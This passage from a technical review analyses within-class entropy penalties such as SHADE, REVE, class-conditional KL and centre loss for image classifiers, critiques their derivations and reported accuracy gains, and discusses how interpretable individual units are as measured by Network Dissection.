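where the sum runs over layers, units and images in the batch. Storing two moving averages per unit adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

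With the starting means, three pre-activations give these penalties:

| Pre-activation z | Share "present" | Squared distance to μ₀ = −1 | Squared distance to μ₁ = 1 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 9 | 1 | 2.08 |

For z = 0.5, the penalty is 0.61 × 2.25 + 0.39 × 0.25 ≈ 1.46. If these three images were the whole batch, the means would then move to about −0.86 and 1.07.

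The slope of the penalty determines how training moves a unit. For positive z and the starting means, the formula simplifies to (z − 1)² + 4z exp(−z), and its slope is 2(z − 1)(1 − 2 exp(−z)). The slope is zero at z = 1 and at z = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the point where the soft assignment is even. Training therefore pushes values above 0.69 towards 1 and values below it towards −1. This matches Blot and colleagues' account, in which one part of the gradient widens the gap between positive and negative detections and another gathers the values around the mean of the likelier group.

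However, the penalty differs between the two groups. A value at the "absent" mean of −1 has no penalty, but a value at the "present" mean of 1 has a penalty of 1.47, because it counts 37% as "absent" and is 2 away from the "absent" mean. Early in training, SHADE's penalty is therefore lowest for a unit that never switches on. The gap narrows as the "present" mean grows. If that mean is 5 and the "absent" mean is still −1, a value of 5 has a penalty of only 0.24.

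### Does a low SHADE penalty mean low within-class entropy?

The final SHADE formula contains no class labels, so shuffling the labels of a batch would leave its penalty unchanged. The labels affect training only through the classification error. The link between SHADE and H(Z_i|Y) depends on the assumption that I(Z_i;Y) = I(Z_i;B).

The chain Y → B → X → Z_i does not imply that equality. By the data-processing inequality, it implies only that I(Z_i;Y) is at most I(Z_i;B), and so

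H(Z_i|B) ≤ H(Z_i|Y)

SHADE lowers a bound on the smaller quantity, which can leave the larger one, its target, unchanged. The two differ by I(Z_i;B|Y), the information the unit gives about the pattern once the class is known. They are equal only if B carries all the class information in the unit and the unit gives no information about B beyond the class.

A wheel detector satisfies both conditions if all cars and trucks have wheels and no boats do. But suppose a unit in the car-and-boat example has a pre-activation of 5 for red vehicles and −5 for blue ones. The pattern "red" determines the value, so H(Z_i|B) is zero, while H(Z_i|Y) is 1 bit because half the cars and half the boats are red. Once the moving averages have settled, this unit's SHADE penalty is about 0.33 per image, although its variance within each class is 25. The penalty therefore puts very little pressure on the network to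 discard the colour.

Blot and colleagues themselves describe units for which the equality should fail. They expect most features, especially in early layers, to take similar values for inputs of different classes. A pattern that appears in only some images of a class creates a gap between H(Z_i|B) and H(Z_i|Y).

SHADE therefore rewards units that take two well-separated values, which is different from rewarding low within-class entropy. The table compares four ways of storing class and colour in two units. In the first three, each unit is either 5 or −5. In the last, a 45-degree rotation of the first layer makes each unit a blend that takes the value 7.07, 0 or −7.07.

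| Units | Sum of within-class variances | SHADE per image |
|---|---|---|
| Class, colour | 25 | 0.67 |
| Class, class XOR colour | 25 | 0.67 |
| Colour, class XOR colour | 50 | 0.67 |
| Two blends of class and colour | 25 | 16.7 |

The summed variance is the same for the readable layer and its blended copy, as it is under any rotation (see the previous section). SHADE is about 25 times higher for the blended units, because they take three values, which two group means can't fit well. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to inspect single units, and it comes from the binary variable, not from the information bottleneck. But SHADE gives the same score to all three layers of two-valued units, including the one in which neither unit alone gives any information about the class. It therefore doesn't distinguish a unit for red paint from an XOR unit that no one would recognise.

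A further problem is that the variance, like differential entropy, depends on the scale of the numbers. A unit that takes the values 1 and −1 has a SHADE penalty of about 0.54 per image. If the network shrinks those values to 0.1 and −0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.01, although the unit still separates the same images. Shrinking does not always lower the penalty. Going from ±5 to ±2.5 raises it from 0.33 to 0.95, because the soft assignment becomes less certain. Close to zero, though, nearly every value counts as "absent", and SHADE reduces to an ordinary variance, which shrinks toward zero along with the values.

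Dropping the logarithm makes this worse. With the logarithm, halving a unit's spread lowers the bound by 1 bit whether the spread falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. Without it, the first change lowers the variance by 12 and the second by 0.12, so units with large spreads dominate the sum of variances, and shrinking them is the easiest way to reduce it.

Choi and Rhee (2018), in *Utilizing Class Information for Deep Network Representation Shaping*, measured how much activations shrink under a simpler penalty, the variance of each unit within each class. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the average size of the positive activations in the penalised layer from 4.93 to 0.63, and the overall variance from 9.05 to 0.05. They then rescaled every unit to a range of 0 to 10 to cancel the shrinking. On that scale, the within-class variance fell only from 1.33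 to 0.74. So the penalty did make each class more compact, but most of the raw reduction came from smaller activations. Choi and Rhee call this shrinking "activation squashing" and did not try to prevent it. SHADE uses a different formula, but it also penalises squared distances, and the raw value of either penalty is a poor guide to how much information a layer has lost.

### The binarised-activation test

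Blot and colleagues tested the assumption about B directly. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced the ReLU in one layer with a two-valued function. Each unit output the average of its positive values if its pre-activation was at least that large, and zero otherwise. They then retrained the layers above that layer so they could adapt. If one bit per unit contains the class information that later layers use, accuracy should barely change.

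| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Late layer binarised | Middle layer binarised | First layer binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 64.68 | 64.92 | 62.45 | 61.13 |
| AlexNet-like network | 83.25 | 82.71 | 82.38 | 82.01 |
| Inception | 91.34 | 91.41 | 90.88 | 90.21 |
| ResNet | 93.24 | 92.67 | 92.09 | 91.99 |

The loss was at most 1.25 percentage points in the three deeper networks, which include the image classifiers Inception and ResNet, and reached 3.55 points in the three-layer network. In every network, it was largest when Blot and colleagues binarised the first layer. They concluded that a binary variable holds most of the class information in a unit, at every depth.

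The test supports a weaker conclusion because it binarises a whole layer and measures what all its units can do together. A layer of 1,000 on/off units can hold up to 1,000 bits, and ten classes need only about 3.3, so the layer can keep the class information even if many single units lose part of theirs. Retraining the layers above may also let the network recover the information from a new combination of units. The binary variable in the test also differs slightly from the one in the penalty. The test puts the threshold at the average positive value, whereas the soft assignment in SHADE gives the two states equal probability at an activation of 0.69.

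More importantly, the test covers only one of the two conditions, because it checks whether B keeps the class information but not whether B also carries information beyond the class. The red-paint unit would pass, since replacing its values of 5 and −5 with two other values loses nothing, yet it would still have one bit of within-class entropy. A test of the other condition would compare a unit's on/off pattern among images of the same class, or estimate H(Z|Y) before and after training with SHADE. Blot and colleagues state that SHADE has a positive effect on H(Z|Y), but their experiments measure accuracy.

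### REVE: penalising what the classifier uses

Two of SHADE's designers also worked on *REVE* (Saporta, Chen and colleagues, 2019), published a year later. It still targets the within-class entropy, but it estimates that entropy differently and applies the penalty only to the last hidden layer. In most classifiers, each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's values plus a constant. When the layer has more units than there are classes, some changes to Z don't affect any score, so compressing that part of Z is pointless.

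Saporta and colleagues therefore split Z into a part R that determines the scores and a remainder that has no effect on them. Suppose a layer has two units, the score for "car" is z₁ + z₂ and the score for "boat" is −z₁ − z₂. The point (3, 1) splits into R = (2, 2) and a remainder of (1, −1). Both (3, 1) and (2, 2) give scores of 4 and −4, because the remainder's two values sum to zero. For a real network, they compute R = VVᵀZ, where V comes from a singular value decomposition of the classifier's weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ.

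One of the networks in the *REVE* experiments has 1,000 units before a ten-class output, so R has at most ten independent directions and the unpenalised remainder has at least 990. Colour, pose and background can stay in that remainder, and a person inspecting the raw units would still find them there. Each coordinate of R is also a weighted mixture of the raw units, so a tidy distribution for that coordinate does not imply a tidy distribution for any unit. Saporta and colleagues plotted five coordinates of Z and of R from networks trained without REVE and saw two humps, which they read as a possible sign of patterns being present or absent.

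To estimate the entropy, they use the identity

H(R|Y) = H(R) + H(Y|R) − H(Y)

Saporta and colleagues drop H(Y) because the data set fixes it. For the other two terms, H(R) and H(Y|R), they use variational bounds, which replace an unknown distribution with a model. If q is any model of how R is distributed, the average of −log q(R) is at least H(R), and equals it only when q is correct. A better model therefore gives a tighter bound. Similarly, H(Y|R) is at most the average of −log(probability of the correct class), where they take the probability from the network's own output.

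That last quantity is the cross-entropy, which is already in the training loss. At a typical penalty weight of about 10⁻⁴, REVE increases its influence by about a hundredth of a percent. REVE's main addition is the term −log q(R), which penalizes the total entropy of R and, like SHADE, doesn't use the labels. REVE, however, has a mathematical justification for leaving them out, because total entropy plus class uncertainty equals within-class entropy plus a constant, with no assumption about patterns.

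The model q treats the coordinates of R as independent and gives each one a mixture of two bell curves:

q(r) = α N(r; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − α) N(r; μ₀, σ₀²)

Here N(r; μ, σ²) is the height at r of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and α is the share of values in the "present" mode. Mixtures are usually fitted by alternating between estimating which mode each value belongs to and recalculating the modes, but mini-batches are generally too small for this. Saporta and colleagues instead set the probability of "present" to the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−r)), because in their networks one mode tended to be positive and the other negative. They then compute α, the means and the variances from the batch. For r = 0.5, the sigmoid gives 62% and SHADE's rule gives 39%; for r = −1, they give 27% and zero.

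A single bell curve would be a far worse model of a two-valued coordinate than a mixture. If the coordinate is 5 or −5 with equal probability, plus noise of variance 0.01 (the size they typically added), its differential entropy is about −0.3 bits. A two-mode mixture can match this value, while the best single bell curve gives a bound of about 4.4 bits. With the single curve, the network could lower the penalty by pulling the two modes together. In their comparison, the mixture also gave a lower classification error.

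The noise partly addresses SHADE's problem with scale. If the coordinates shrink while the noise stays the same size, the two modes eventually merge, and the noisy version of R loses information. But Saporta and colleagues compute the prediction from the average over the noise, which is the noise-free value. Unless the main classification error also includes the noise, only REVE's own copy of the cross-entropy increases when this information is lost, and that copy has a tiny weight.

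Treating the coordinates as independent is the weaker part of the construction. In the network with 1,000 units, R's 1,000 coordinates vary in only ten directions, so they depend heavily on one another, and summing over them counts the same variation many times. R's joint differential entropy across all 1,000 dimensions is minus infinity, so the bound is infinitely loose. Writing R in its ten independent directions would avoid this, but those directions would correspond even less closely to the network's own units.

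### Distances to reference distributions

Networks with a noisy layer, where each image x produces a cloud of values q(z|x), allow a bound of a different kind. The tool for comparing clouds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(p‖q) = the average, under p, of log(p/q)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The deep variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues penalises the KL from each image's distribution over representations to one reference distribution shared by all images. Class-conditional versions give each class its own reference, r(z|y). Amjad and Geiger proposed one in their 2019 draft, with units independent within each class. Fischer trained with another and called the reference a "backward encoder" because it goes from the label back to the representation.

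Suppose a noisy unit's output follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred at 5 for red cars, 3 for blue cars, −3 for blue boats and −5 for red boats. The KL between two bell curves with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). If the class references are centred at 4 and −4, every image's curve is centred 1 away from its reference, and the penalty is 0.5 nats, or 0.7 bits. With a single reference centred at 0, the average penalty over the four groups is 8.5 nats, or 12.3 bits.

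The layer cannot hold more than 2 bits about four images, so over 10 of those 12.3 bits measure only how badly one bell curve fits two classes. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the exact accounting for both penalties:

global KL = I(X;Z) + mismatch with the shared reference

class-conditional KL = I(X;Z|Y) + average mismatch with the class references

Each penalty is therefore an upper bound on the information it targets, and the bound is exact when the references match the real distributions. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a later paper on Fischer's method, makes the same comparison and points out that a reference shared by all classes gives a looser bound on I(X;Z|Y).

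Zhang and colleagues proposed using both penalties at once:

loss = classification error + β_g × global KL + β_c × class-conditional KL

Their references for the classes are bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on the corners of a regular simplex. With two classes the corners are the ends of a line, with three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. All the centres are equally far apart, and training adjusts only the size, orientation and position of the figure. This answers the question of how to choose the centres, which Amjad and Geiger had left open. The drawback for someone inspecting the layer is that the references treat all classes as equally different, so the centre for wolves is as far from the one for dogs as from the one for trucks.

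They argue that both penalties are needed. A global penalty alone cannot control which information a layer keeps, as the earlier example of two layers with equal total entropy showed. A class-conditional penalty alone cannot limit the total information. For example, a layer that copies the class label has zero within-class information, just like a layer that outputs a constant. More generally, any attribute that the class determines, such as wheels in the car-and-boat example, adds nothing to I(X;Z|Y), so the class-conditional term does not penalize it. They also prove that the weighted sum of the two penalties bounds the information about both attributes that vary within a class and attributes that the class determines.

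Both counterexamples are correct, but they compare penalties without the classification error. Adding it changes the picture. If the cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z), substituting I(X;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) + I(X;Z|Y) turns the exact version of their loss into

(1 − β_g) H(Y|Z) + (β_g + β_c) I(X;Z|Y) + a constant

For β_g below 1, this objective has the same optima as one with a single within-class penalty of weight (β_g + β_c)/(1 − β_g). The weights of 0.003 each that Zhang and colleagues used on a full set of blood-cell images are equivalent to one weight of about 0.00602. This extends the equivalence that Amjad and Geiger proved for the global penalty alone. The global term is not needed to distinguish a layer that copies the class from a constant one, because the classification error already does so.

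Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary bottleneck objective can take this form when the condition is the class. They object that its one weight ties the reward for class information to the penalty on everything else. With two weights and a classification error, however, the exact loss still has only one trade-off to set, so any practical benefit of using both penalties in classification must come from the mismatch terms or from how training proceeds. That benefit appears to be small. With 160 training images, balanced accuracy was 63.49% with neither penalty, 71.84% with the class-conditional penalty alone, and 72.22% with both.

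The argument is stronger when the condition is something other than the label being predicted. Zhang and colleagues use a network that labels each pixel in a retinal image as vessel or not, and they condition on how many pixels in the surrounding 3 × 3 square belong to a vessel, which gives more information than the pixel's own label. The two weights then no longer reduce to one, and the class-conditional term effectively rewards the layer for keeping information about the neighbourhood.

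Neither KL penalty favours interpretable units by itself. The class references spread equally in all directions, and the simplex can have any orientation. Rotating the layer and its noise together therefore leaves the class-conditional KL unchanged. It also leaves the global KL unchanged if the global reference spreads equally in all directions. Amjad and Geiger's independent units would break this symmetry if each unit could have its own spread within a class.

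### Centre loss and class-conditional decorrelation

Two older kinds of penalty work directly on the geometry, without information theory. Centre loss, introduced for face recognition, penalises the squared distance between each image's representation and the centre of its class. When every cloud has the same variance as its reference, the class-conditional KL is half this squared distance, so centre loss is close to that penalty with the noise removed. The within-class variance penalty of Choi and Rhee does nearly the same thing, with class centres computed from the current batch. They first tried to push the classes apart instead, but training became unstable. Their penalty needs several images of each class in a batch, so they raised the batch size from 100 to 500 for a data set with 100 classes. SHADE's binary variable avoids this difficulty. Both penalties sum squared distances over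 units, so they give the same score to the layer with class and colour units and to its blended copy.

Class-conditional decorrelation penalises units that vary together within a class. It squares the covariance between every pair of units in each class and adds up the results. Take the layer with a colour unit and an XOR unit, both with values of 5 and −5. Their covariance is zero over all images, so an ordinary decorrelation penalty is zero too. But it is −25 among cars and 25 among boats, so the class-conditional penalty is large. The penalty is zero for separate class and colour units, and positive for the two blends, which vary together within each class. In principle, this penalty comes closest of those here to the independence within classes that makes a naive Bayes reading of the units possible. Like the unit-wise entropy, though, it gives the same score to a layer with class and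 colour units as to one with class and XOR units. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) lists a related penalty on the "stable rank" of each class, which is lowest when all the images of a class lie along a single line through the origin.

The measured effects are weaker than the algebra suggests. In the digit network, Choi and Rhee's class-conditional decorrelation lowered the average covariance between units from 2.08 to 0.02, but mostly by shrinking the activations. Correlation, which does not depend on scale, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 within classes and rose from 0.27 to 0.31 across all images. The within-class variance penalty made the units' activations more compact within each class, but it raised the within-class correlation to 0.25, making the units slightly more dependent on one another.

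## Experiments on accuracy and invariance

Blot and colleagues (2018) tested SHADE by classification accuracy, and Saporta and colleagues (2019) did the same for REVE. The networks are small by current standards, so the accuracies are now useful for evaluating the penalties rather than as records.

### SHADE on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, Blot and colleagues compared SHADE with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They tuned the strength of each method separately. The paper exists in two versions from 2018, a longer one and a shorter conference one, and their test accuracies (in %) differ:

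| Network | Version | No penalty | Weight decay | Dropout | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | longer | 64.68 | 66.52 | 66.70 | 70.45 |
| Three-layer network | conference | 62.38 | 62.69 | 65.37 | 66.05 |
| AlexNet-like network | longer | 83.25 | 83.54 | 85.95 | 85.96 |
| AlexNet-like network | conference | 83.25 | 83.54 | 85.95 | 85.45 |
| Inception | longer | 91.21 | 92.87 | 91.34 | 93.56 |
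| Inception | conference | 90.97 | 91.87 | 91.11 | 93.28 |
| ResNet | longer | 92.95 | 93.84 | 93.31 | 93.87 |
| ResNet | conference | 89.84 | 91.71 | 89.94 | 92.15 |

In the longer version, Blot and colleagues say that SHADE beats weight decay and dropout on every network. On the AlexNet-like network its lead over dropout is 0.01 points, or one test image, and on ResNet its lead over weight decay is three images. At about 94% accuracy, the sampling error on 10,000 images is about 0.24 points, and neither version reports the variation between training runs. In the conference version, SHADE is half a point behind dropout on the AlexNet-like network. SHADE is ahead on the three-layer network and on Inception in both versions, but its lead on the three-layer network falls from 3.75 points to 0.68.

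The ImageNet experiment has a different weakness. Blot and colleagues started from ResNet-101, a 101-layer network already trained on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which its first guess was right, was 77.56%. They moved the trained weights into WELDON, a modified architecture that combines evidence from different image regions differently, and top-1 accuracy was then 78.51%. They then fine-tuned the network (continued its training in small steps) with SHADE in the loss, and top-1 accuracy reached 80.14% after eight passes through the data.

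The last step added 1.63 points, but the weights came from a different architecture, so continued training might have helped even without SHADE (β = 0). Blot and colleagues report no control that fine-tunes the same network without the penalty, so the two effects can't be separated. The experiment does show that SHADE runs on a large network with 1,000 classes and batches of only 16 images, which is the situation they designed the binary variable for.

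### REVE, and a second look at SHADE

A year later, Saporta and colleagues compared REVE with other methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They trained all the networks themselves, and their baseline already included weight decay. The table gives test errors in %, so lower is better:

| Data set and network | Baseline | Dropout | SHADE + dropout | REVE + dropout |
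|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 15.62 | 12.63 | 13.93 | 12.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 6.10 | 6.04 | 5.90 | 5.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 4.08 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 3.88 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 48.29 | 41.32 | 41.25 | 41.13 |
| CIFAR-100, Inception | 27.36 | 27.26 | 26.99 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 20.70 | 20.16 | 20.37 | 20.05 |

REVE with dropout has the lowest error in every row. Its lead over dropout alone is 1.24 points for Inception on CIFAR-100 and at most 0.26 points in the other rows, and the table has no error bars. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, REVE alone lowers the baseline error by 0.22 points and dropout alone lowers it by 6.97. On SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, REVE is compared only with the baseline. It lowers the error from 7.68% to 6.55% with AlexNet, from 3.78% to 3.29% with Inception and from 3.40% to 3.11% with ResNet.

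The results for SHADE are more surprising, because two of its designers were among the researchers who reran it. SHADE with dropout beats dropout alone in only three of the six rows. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it is 1.30 points worse than dropout alone, although the conference version of the SHADE paper reported a gain of 0.76 points for the same combination. With ResNet, it is worse than the baseline.

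The rerun is an imperfect test of SHADE because Saporta and colleagues trained it only with dropout, which the conference version had found to lower SHADE's accuracy on Inception and ResNet. But the baselines had also improved, and the ResNet baseline reached 95.92% accuracy (4.08% error), well above every SHADE figure from 2018. Part of SHADE's original advantage probably came from comparison with less well-trained networks.

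### Does the gain depend on the class?

In theory, these penalties help because they remove variation within classes without removing the differences between classes. The best test of this explanation is Choi and Rhee's comparison of their within-class variance penalty with a penalty on each unit's variance over all images. They expected the second penalty to hurt because it pushes a unit towards the same value for every class.

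Both penalties improved accuracy in these experiments. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average error over five runs was 26.64% without a penalty, 21.58% with the within-class penalty and 21.44% with the all-class penalty. With a different training algorithm, the errors were 25.78%, 24.42% and 25.01%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, they were 61.26%, 56.75% and 57.68%, so the all-class penalty reduced error by about four-fifths as much as the within-class penalty.

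Class information therefore helps in most of these comparisons, but a penalty can produce most of the benefit without it. This makes better accuracy weaker evidence of lower H(Z|Y). A network may classify better because its activations are smaller or less spread out overall, while the share of information that varies within a class stays about the same. The same caution applies to SHADE, whose formula contains no class labels.

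### Invariance to colour and texture

A layer is invariant to an attribute, such as the background, if changing that attribute leaves Z unchanged. Blot and colleagues tested for invariance on MNIST-M, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which patches of photographs supply the colours and textures of the digit and its background. These colours and textures don't help identify the digit, so MNIST-M is a suitable test of a penalty meant to discard such information.

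Blot and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on subsets of different sizes, with equal numbers of each digit. With fewer than 1,000 training images, SHADE raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points. In a similar experiment with Inception on CIFAR-10, the gain was 6 points with 4,000 training images. These are the largest effects in the SHADE paper. However, they chose the penalty weight for each subset using 5,000 labelled validation images, 20 times the size of the subset with 250 training images. Someone with only 250 labelled images could not tune the penalty so well.

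The SHADE paper also shows digits that the unpenalised network got wrong and the SHADE network got right. These images have busy colours and textures, and the paper takes them to illustrate that SHADE ignores irrelevant visual information. They are weak evidence, because they were chosen because the SHADE network got them right, and the paper does not show digits that only the unpenalised network got right.

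With MNIST-M, one could test more directly whether the layer discards colour and texture, either by pasting the same digit onto many backgrounds and measuring how much the layer changes, or by training a small classifier on Z to recover the background colour. Blot and colleagues report neither measurement, so the loss of colour and texture is only inferred from accuracy. That inference is uncertain because SHADE barely penalises a unit that takes one value for red and another for blue.

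Even if the network discarded the backgrounds, individual units might not track a loop or a vertical stroke, because the information about the digit could still be spread over many units in a form that is hard to interpret.

### Two KL penalties with little training data

The most recent results come from Zhang and colleagues, who combined a global and a class-conditional KL penalty. They ran each main comparison ten times and tested in particular what happens when labelled images are scarce.

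The experiments on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of eight types of blood cell, measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Using both penalties raised it from 92.90% to 94.52% with all 11,959 training images and from 45.31% to 48.72% with 32. The gain was largest, at almost nine points, with 160 images, and the class-conditional penalty alone achieved nearly all of that gain.

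In the 160-image setting, centre loss, the older penalty on distances from class centres, reached 68.85% in a separate set of five runs, against 71.29% for the two KL penalties. Stronger weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, all reached 65.05% or less. Much of the gain therefore comes from pulling the images of a class together, whether or not the penalty is derived from information theory.

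The other experiments included segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as part of a blood vessel or not. The usual score is intersection over union: the area that the prediction and the correct answer share, divided by the area that either covers. The table gives balanced accuracy for CIFAR-100 and intersection over union for the other sets, all in %:

| Data set | Training images | Neither penalty | Global only | Class-conditional only | Both |
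|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 56.01 | 57.95 | 57.79 | 58.04 |
| DRIVE (retinal vessels) | 20 | 55.58 | 58.23 | 58.20 | 58.26 |
| STARE (retinal vessels) | 12 | 50.49 | 53.02 | 53.12 | 53.18 |
| CHASEDB1 (retinal vessels) | 20 | 55.25 | 57.24 | 57.20 | 57.39 |
| GLAS (glands in colon tissue) | 120 | 81.31 | 81.49 | 81.18 | 81.58 |
| GLAS | 8 | 60.09 | 60.39 | 54.39 | 61.06 |
| GLAS | 4 | 53.68 | 54.60 | 54.40 | 54.78 |

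Using both penalties gives the best average in every row, but on CIFAR-100 and the vessel images the three penalised versions differ by less than the variation between runs. The evaluation sets are also small, with eight images each for STARE and CHASEDB1.

For GLAS with eight training images, the class-conditional penalty alone lowered the score by 5.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was 4.7 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, a penalty on variation within a condition can remove something the task needs, and Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains when that variation carries meaning for the task.

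### How much entropy a layer needs

All these penalties reduce how much a layer varies, and beyond some point this stops a network from learning. In *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization*, Peer, Keulen and colleagues (2022) studied layers that vary too little, the opposite of the problem SHADE addresses. They measure a layer's "batch-entropy" by averaging ½ log(2πe σ² + 1) over its units, where σ² is a unit's variance over a batch of images from all classes. The result is zero when no unit's output varies across the batch.

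Once one layer is constant, all later layers are constant too, and the network gives every image the same class probabilities. If the batch has equal numbers of images from each of the c classes, the correction to the last layer's weights then depends only on the difference between those probabilities and 1/c, not on the labels of individual images. Training moves every probability to 1/c and then stops.

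The experiments match this account. A plain 30-layer network trained on MNIST digits reached 11.35% accuracy, the score of a network that answers "1" for every test image. Adding a term that keeps each layer's batch-entropy near a learned positive target raised this to 92.84%. The term also made plain 500-layer networks trainable, with accuracies of 95.2% for a fully connected network and 99.2% for a convolutional one. It helped little when networks already trained well without it. A 10-layer network went from 98.94% to 98.95%, and ResNets, whose shortcuts carry information past each layer, improved in 13 of 15 comparisons, by at most 2.2 percentage points.

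None of this contradicts the within-class penalties in principle. Batch-entropy includes the differences between classes, so a layer can satisfy both requirements. For example, if each unit in a layer outputs 1 for cars and 0 for boats, its within-class entropy is zero, but its variance over a balanced batch is 0.25, which gives a batch-entropy of 0.83 nats.

The danger is that a network can lower the penalty simply by shrinking its activations. If the same unit outputs 0.1 and 0, it distinguishes cars from boats just as well, but its batch-entropy is only 0.02 nats, a tenth of the 0.2 minimum that Peer and colleagues set for their targets. Choi and Rhee observed that deep networks failed to train when the weight of their class-conditional decorrelation penalty was too large. They did not investigate the cause, but nearly constant layers would explain it.

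Peer and colleagues first tried to maximise entropy and got networks with low accuracy, because a unit can always increase its entropy by spreading out its values. BERT, a language model, performed best with an entropy target of about 0.3, compared with about 1.0 for ResNets, and they took this as a sign that some compression helps in BERT.

### From accuracy to single units

The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues showed that accuracy is not a measure of how easy units are to read. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, proved that one can apply any invertible mixing to the units of a linear layer and keep the network's outputs exactly the same by adjusting the next layer. With ReLU units, only rescaling and reordering leave the outputs exactly unchanged, but other mixings can produce nearly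 equivalent networks. Choi and colleagues tried 100 random mixing matrices, readjusting the output weights, and found a network of comparable accuracy in which the average correlation between units was 0.80.

Of the studies in this section, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to describing individual units. In representative BloodMNIST models trained on all the images, the average squared distance from an image to its class centre fell from 709.3 to 3.4 with both penalties, a factor of about 209. Relative to the squared distance between class centres, it fell from 0.437 to 0.049, a factor of about 9. Much of the first drop is therefore due to a smaller overall scale, as in Choi and Rhee's digit network.

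They also calculated how much of the variance in each unit's activity the class explained. For the median unit, this was about 52% without a penalty and about 95% with both penalties. Because the measure does not depend on scale, this is good evidence that the penalties remove within-class variation from single units. But it shows only that a unit's activity depends on the cell type, and the unit may respond to any combination of the eight types. If the class explains 95% of a unit's variance, little is left that could reflect a cell's size, shape or staining.

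Neither the SHADE paper nor the REVE paper measures interpretability in any of the four senses, and no later study seems to have scored networks trained with these penalties by concept matching or by asking people to interpret their units. Researchers who wanted a readable bottleneck have changed the form of Z. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), a study of text classifiers, argues that an ordinary bottleneck representation is not interpretable because it is a compressed list of continuous numbers. It instead builds Z from whole sentences selected from the input, so that a person can read exactly what the bottleneck kept.

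## Observing trained networks: which units match human concepts

Researchers have measured how well units in many ordinary networks match human concepts, and have asked people to predict what single units respond to. These networks were trained without a within-class penalty, so the results give a baseline for how readable units are and how much within-class variation is left for a penalty to remove.

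### Scoring units against labelled images

For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues merged several image collections into one with labels for 1,197 concepts. Most labels mark single pixels, so the same pixel can belong to "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image. The method then scores one convolutional unit at a time:

1. Pass every image through the network and record the unit's activity at every position.
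2. Find the threshold that the activity exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
3. Enlarge the activity maps to the size of the images. Everything at or above the threshold is the unit's active region.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the active region and the concept share by the area that either covers, summed over the images.

A unit is a detector if its best overlap score is above 0.04, and it gets the label of that one concept.

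Suppose lamps cover 1% of the total image area, a unit's active region covers 0.5%, and half of that region falls on lamps. The shared area is 0.25% and the combined area is 1.25%, so the score is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The cut-off of 0.04 requires only about 12% of the active region to fall on lamps. A unit at the cut-off favours lamps, since random placement would put only 1% of the region there, but most of its strong activity is elsewhere. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. The count is therefore better for comparing networks than for describing a single unit.

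They also checked the labels with people. For each unit of AlexNet, trained to recognise scenes, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from other people and some from the method. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, broke the results down by kind of concept:

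| Layer | Units people could describe | Colour or texture units | Object units | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns cover only the units that people could describe. Even in the fifth layer, raters rejected 29% of the automatic labels, so a detector count is a rough substitute for human judgement. The table also suggests that a within-class penalty such as SHADE, which gives every layer the same weight, would affect these units most in the first two layers. The describable units there respond mostly to colours and textures, which often vary within a class.

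### Turning the axes of a layer

Rotating the fifth layer of AlexNet removed 80% of its distinct concepts. The experiment tested an earlier claim that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were true, a rotation would swap one set of concepts for another and leave their number about the same. Larger rotations removed more concepts. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and on one trained on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

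The next layer can in principle undo a rotation, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy, then reset and retrained the top layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% on the original features and 51.7% on randomly rotated ones. Readable axes therefore have almost no advantage over mixed ones in classification error, which is the practical counterpart of entropy staying the same under relabelling.

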